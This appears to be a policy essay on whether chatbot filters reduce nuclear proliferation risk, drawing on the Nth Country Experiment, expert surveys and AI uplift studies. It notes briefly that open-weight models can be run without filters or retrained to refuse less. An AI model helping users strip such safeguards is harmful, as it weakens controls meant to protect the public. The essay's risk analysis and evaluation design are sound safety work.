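Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary of her views, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater." She argues that a language model's abilities depend on its training data, so a model that never saw nuclear secrets has none for a filter to block. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, reports her related criticism of NNSA's tests, which is that experts who get nothing dangerous from such a model learn that the model lacks the information, not that their questions were thorough.

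Her criticism of the tests is sound. If a 2024 model gave useless answers to all of NNSA's questions, the experts would not know which of those questions a better model could answer, or what they had forgotten to ask. Because the findings are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The problem is less serious for the list of indicators that NNSA gave Anthropic, since weapons experts could have written much of it without testing any model.

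Her argument about the filter is weaker. Public training data includes detailed reprocessing chemistry that officials declassified decades ago, and probably some secrets that leaked or that officials released by mistake. A capable model might also work out things that were not in its training data. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that companies train models in mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell, and that competence relevant to weapons is a by-product.

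Such a by-product has since appeared in biology. In a 2026 test, Anthropic's Fable-class models predicted the effects of genetic changes better than specialized protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

Biologists can check such predictions in a laboratory. A user who asks a model to fill a gap in weapons knowledge usually cannot check the answer, because the relevant measurements are secret. A 2026 model might therefore derive a real secret that an amateur could not tell from a plausible mistake, although a government laboratory could run experiments to find out.

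Khlaaf's premise also applies only to public models. Scientific American reports that the Energy Department's Genesis Mission will use AI to help maintain the US nuclear arsenal, work that involves secret data. Anyone who stole a model trained on such data could run it without a company's chat filter, so protecting the model would depend on computer security.

### What the Nth Country Experiment is taken to show

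In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory ran a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a government with limited resources could produce a credible nuclear weapon design from open literature. The physicists on the project had no nuclear secrets to work from. The name came from a concern among American analysts, who had worried about which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons and, after France did so in 1960, began to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country.

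According to the National Security Archive, David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and unclassified technical support, including computing. Dobson and Selden completed their final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work by the laboratory's count.

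The three physicists in the experiment were above average, which weakens the common claim that it proves nuclear weapons are easy to design. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, said that they ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested that they could not.

It is also unclear whether the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang." Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the laboratory's own calculations differed from the physicists' figures and that its reviewers thought the physicists' confidence was unwarranted. Most of that review is still secret. A State Department announcement from the time called the design workable, so the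 experiment may well have succeeded, but the public record does not prove it.

Wellerstein suspects that confidence is the hardest part of designing a weapon. American and Soviet designers gained it from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their equations. Frank similarly thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to pass on. Specialists call this know-how tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from experienced colleagues. A chatbot can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but it cannot give the user hands-on practice.

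The experiment still weakens Khlaaf's argument, because skilled people apparently made substantial progress on a weapon design without secrets. A model that could search the same literature and reason as well as those physicists might give a government some of the expertise it lacked. It would not provide nuclear material, and producing that was by far the larger task. The design took three people, while the Livermore report estimated that the plant to produce the material would cost $60 million, roughly $600 million today, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

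### Whether material matters more than knowledge

Many nuclear security experts consider access to weapons-usable material the main obstacle to building a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may therefore be more appropriate than concentrating on what AI models can do. For *Revolution or Evolution* (2025), a study sponsored by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka interviewed and surveyed experts. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core nuclear questions. The study summarizes AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility," because AI cannot produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

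The difficulty of getting fissile material keeps a group's chance of building a nuclear weapon small, but help with any other step still raises it. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If a chatbot doubled the second chance, the overall chance would double to 1 in 50,000, the same as if it had doubled the first.

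The exception is a step at which the group would probably succeed anyway. Case Lackner and Kara think that a group without state backing might be able to build a crude device from already public information. If they are right, a chatbot could add less to the design than the example assumes.

Getting fissile material takes knowledge. A government usually makes its own, so it needs expertise in enrichment or reprocessing, among other things. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy it. The experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted thought AI would help attackers most in choosing a site and planning the attack, by combining public documents that are too long and technical for most people to use. Some doubted that this was new, since older software can also sift through large amounts of data.

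The shortage of material is therefore a reason to change what companies filter rather than to stop filtering. A filter that looks only for weapon design covers a step that matters less than producing or stealing material. However, questions about security at nuclear sites will be hard to sort. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they involve little knowledge that is dangerous only in a nuclear setting, because guards, fences and computer networks protect many kinds of site. A filter built around nuclear topics could miss a security question that doesn't mention anything nuclear.

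### Who could use the help

Bajema and Zarka's respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser," meaning that it helps people with expertise and resources more than it helps beginners. The table shows what that judgment implies for four kinds of user.

| Who is asking | Main obstacle | Where written help could matter | What a filter on a company's chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
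| An individual | Material, money and practical skill | Very little for a nuclear weapon | Refuse weapon-design questions at low cost to other users |
| An organized group | Getting material | Planning a theft or purchase, and checking what its own recruits advise | Reveal a pattern of questions that staff could report |
| A state with a civilian nuclear program | Producing material without being caught | Solving production problems and covering gaps in its expertise | Withhold the best models' help, but not that of models the state runs itself |
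| A state that already has nuclear weapons | Few technical obstacles | Little, because it has its own experts and test data | Almost nothing |

Many of the experts interviewed by Bajema and Zarka said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. This is the best argument against worrying about individuals. An organized group could recruit a few specialists, but it would still need material. Selden, looking back on the Livermore experiment, thought a terrorist group could develop a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

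An AI's technical answers matter most for a state with a civilian nuclear program, because its engineers can understand them, test them and ask better follow-up questions. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI might help troubleshoot enrichment, though they expected poor data and the complexity of the process to limit its usefulness. Bajema and Zarka also expect countries new to weapons work to gain more than established nuclear powers, which improved their designs long ago.

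Allison and Herzog worry that AI could help a state hide a nuclear weapons program. They draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that build up civilian technology and postpone the decision ("hedging"), pursue a weapon in secret ("hiding") or race for one openly ("sprinting"). If AI can replace scarce specialists, a hiding state needs to recruit fewer of them, and foreign intelligence agencies have fewer people to notice.

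Allison and Herzog express the contest as a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the ability to evade detection at time t, and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect a program. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P minus D, begins at −30, which means detection has the advantage. P then grows smoothly as commercial technology improves, while D rises in steps, usually after a crisis. In a simpler case than this model, if P gained 10 points a year and D stayed the same, P would equal D after three years.

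These starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the index is not meant to predict anything. It helps show how slow-moving inspectors could lose a large lead, but it cannot establish how much AI helps a secret program.

A state hiding a nuclear weapons program has a reason to avoid an American company's chatbot even without a filter, because the company may keep records and share them with the US government. Monitoring that the state knows about could therefore deter it without flagging any of its questions. The state's engineers would probably run a model on their own computers instead.

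### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately, without the company's filter. Users can also retrain it to refuse less, and some of these models, such as Mistral Large 3 in the RefusalBench biology test, already refuse few requests.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best company-hosted models. If the gap were nine months, a filter on the leading hosted models would delay unfiltered access to any particular ability by about nine months. That is short compared with a ten-year weapons program, but the program would also be using a weaker model throughout, which could matter if its hardest problems needed the strongest one. Filters on company-hosted models are therefore more useful while the gap is wide, and would be of very little use if it closed.

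Developers of open-weight models could remove dangerous nuclear material from the training data before release. If Khlaaf is right that a model is only as good as its data, this should work well, and it would protect models that no hosted filter can reach. The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising but says its effectiveness is an open question. A model that can derive missing facts would regain some of what was removed. Developers also could not remove the physics that weapons and reactors share without making the model useless to reactor engineers.

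### Stating the risk and trusting the people who define it

Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault that precautions make sense because nobody knows what models will be able to do in a few years. But he wanted Anthropic to describe the risk it was worried about in more detail, and warned that classification requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into a filter.

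A company could say which proliferation risk concerns it most without revealing any secrets. Its main concern might be a government that has a research reactor and could save a year by using a chatbot to solve reprocessing problems. That would justify monitoring long, detailed conversations about producing fissile material. If its main concern were a lone amateur with a weapon design, refusing design questions would be enough. Until a company names the risk, outsiders cannot judge whether its filter covers the right subjects or whether its false alarms are justified.

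His concern about trust is harder to answer. Officials who write a secret list are not affected when an AI refuses to answer a student, so they have reason to make the list too broad. Because the list is secret, few people can point out what they left out.

Two groups have proposed involving more outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a February 2026 meeting, recommends regular exchanges among government, AI developers, national laboratories and outside experts. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts jointly decide which AI abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. This proposal followed a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026.

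Such a forum could openly debate the risk a company has stated, but it could check a controlled list only if some of its members were allowed to see it. It would therefore do more to meet Stephenson's request than to address his concern about trust.

### What evidence would show a benefit

The most direct evidence would come from a controlled study of uplift, or how much AI adds. To measure what a filter contributes, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it:

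benefit of the filter = uplift without the filter − uplift with the filter

The comparison group should be able to use open-weight models as well as search engines, because someone refused by one chatbot can turn to another. If the people using open-weight models did as well as those using the unfiltered hosted model, the filter would have prevented nothing.

No public study appears to have tested whether filtering nuclear answers reduces the risk of proliferation, but one has measured uplift from AI in a nuclear scenario. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights with 527 non-experts. The participants wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only internet search, another had an AI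 model from the start, and a third planned with search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 26% of the nuclear cases, but good instruction did not reliably lead to better plans, and they found no material uplift for the nuclear scenario.

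In the nuclear scenario, participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. They did not have to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or design anything, and none had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. The result is therefore evidence about amateurs trying to obtain material, and it cannot show whether a chatbot would help a government's engineers produce it.

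The study could also have missed a moderate effect. It counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written with AI from the start and in revised plans. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points and the correction covered ten comparisons (both figures are invented). With 46 people using the model from the start and 89 using only search, the study would have had about an even chance of detecting a true 10-point improvement between those two groups, without also requiring one in the revised plans.

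Amazon's safeguards make the result even harder to interpret. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) reports what is probably the same study or an overlapping one, with nearly 800 participants. It presents the low nuclear result as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work. But the result is evidence about those systems only if they were on during the test, and in that case they may have kept the model from giving useful information it could otherwise have provided.

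The radiological result comes closest to public evidence that safeguards reduce uplift. After finding the problem, Amazon trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a follow-up test, but they give no scores for that test. Because Amazon changed the model and the filters together, the improvement cannot be credited to the filters alone.

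A more useful nuclear study would recruit experienced engineers, because written help could matter most to them. Researchers could ask them to diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant unrelated to weapons, and compare their progress with search, an open-weight model and a leading hosted model. That would measure how much AI helps with industrial troubleshooting without producing anything secret. NNSA could run a version with real nuclear problems in a secure facility, with the company's filter on for half of the participants. NNSA would have to repeat the study as models improved. Bajema and Zarka recommend frequent uplift measurements across many models for the same reason.
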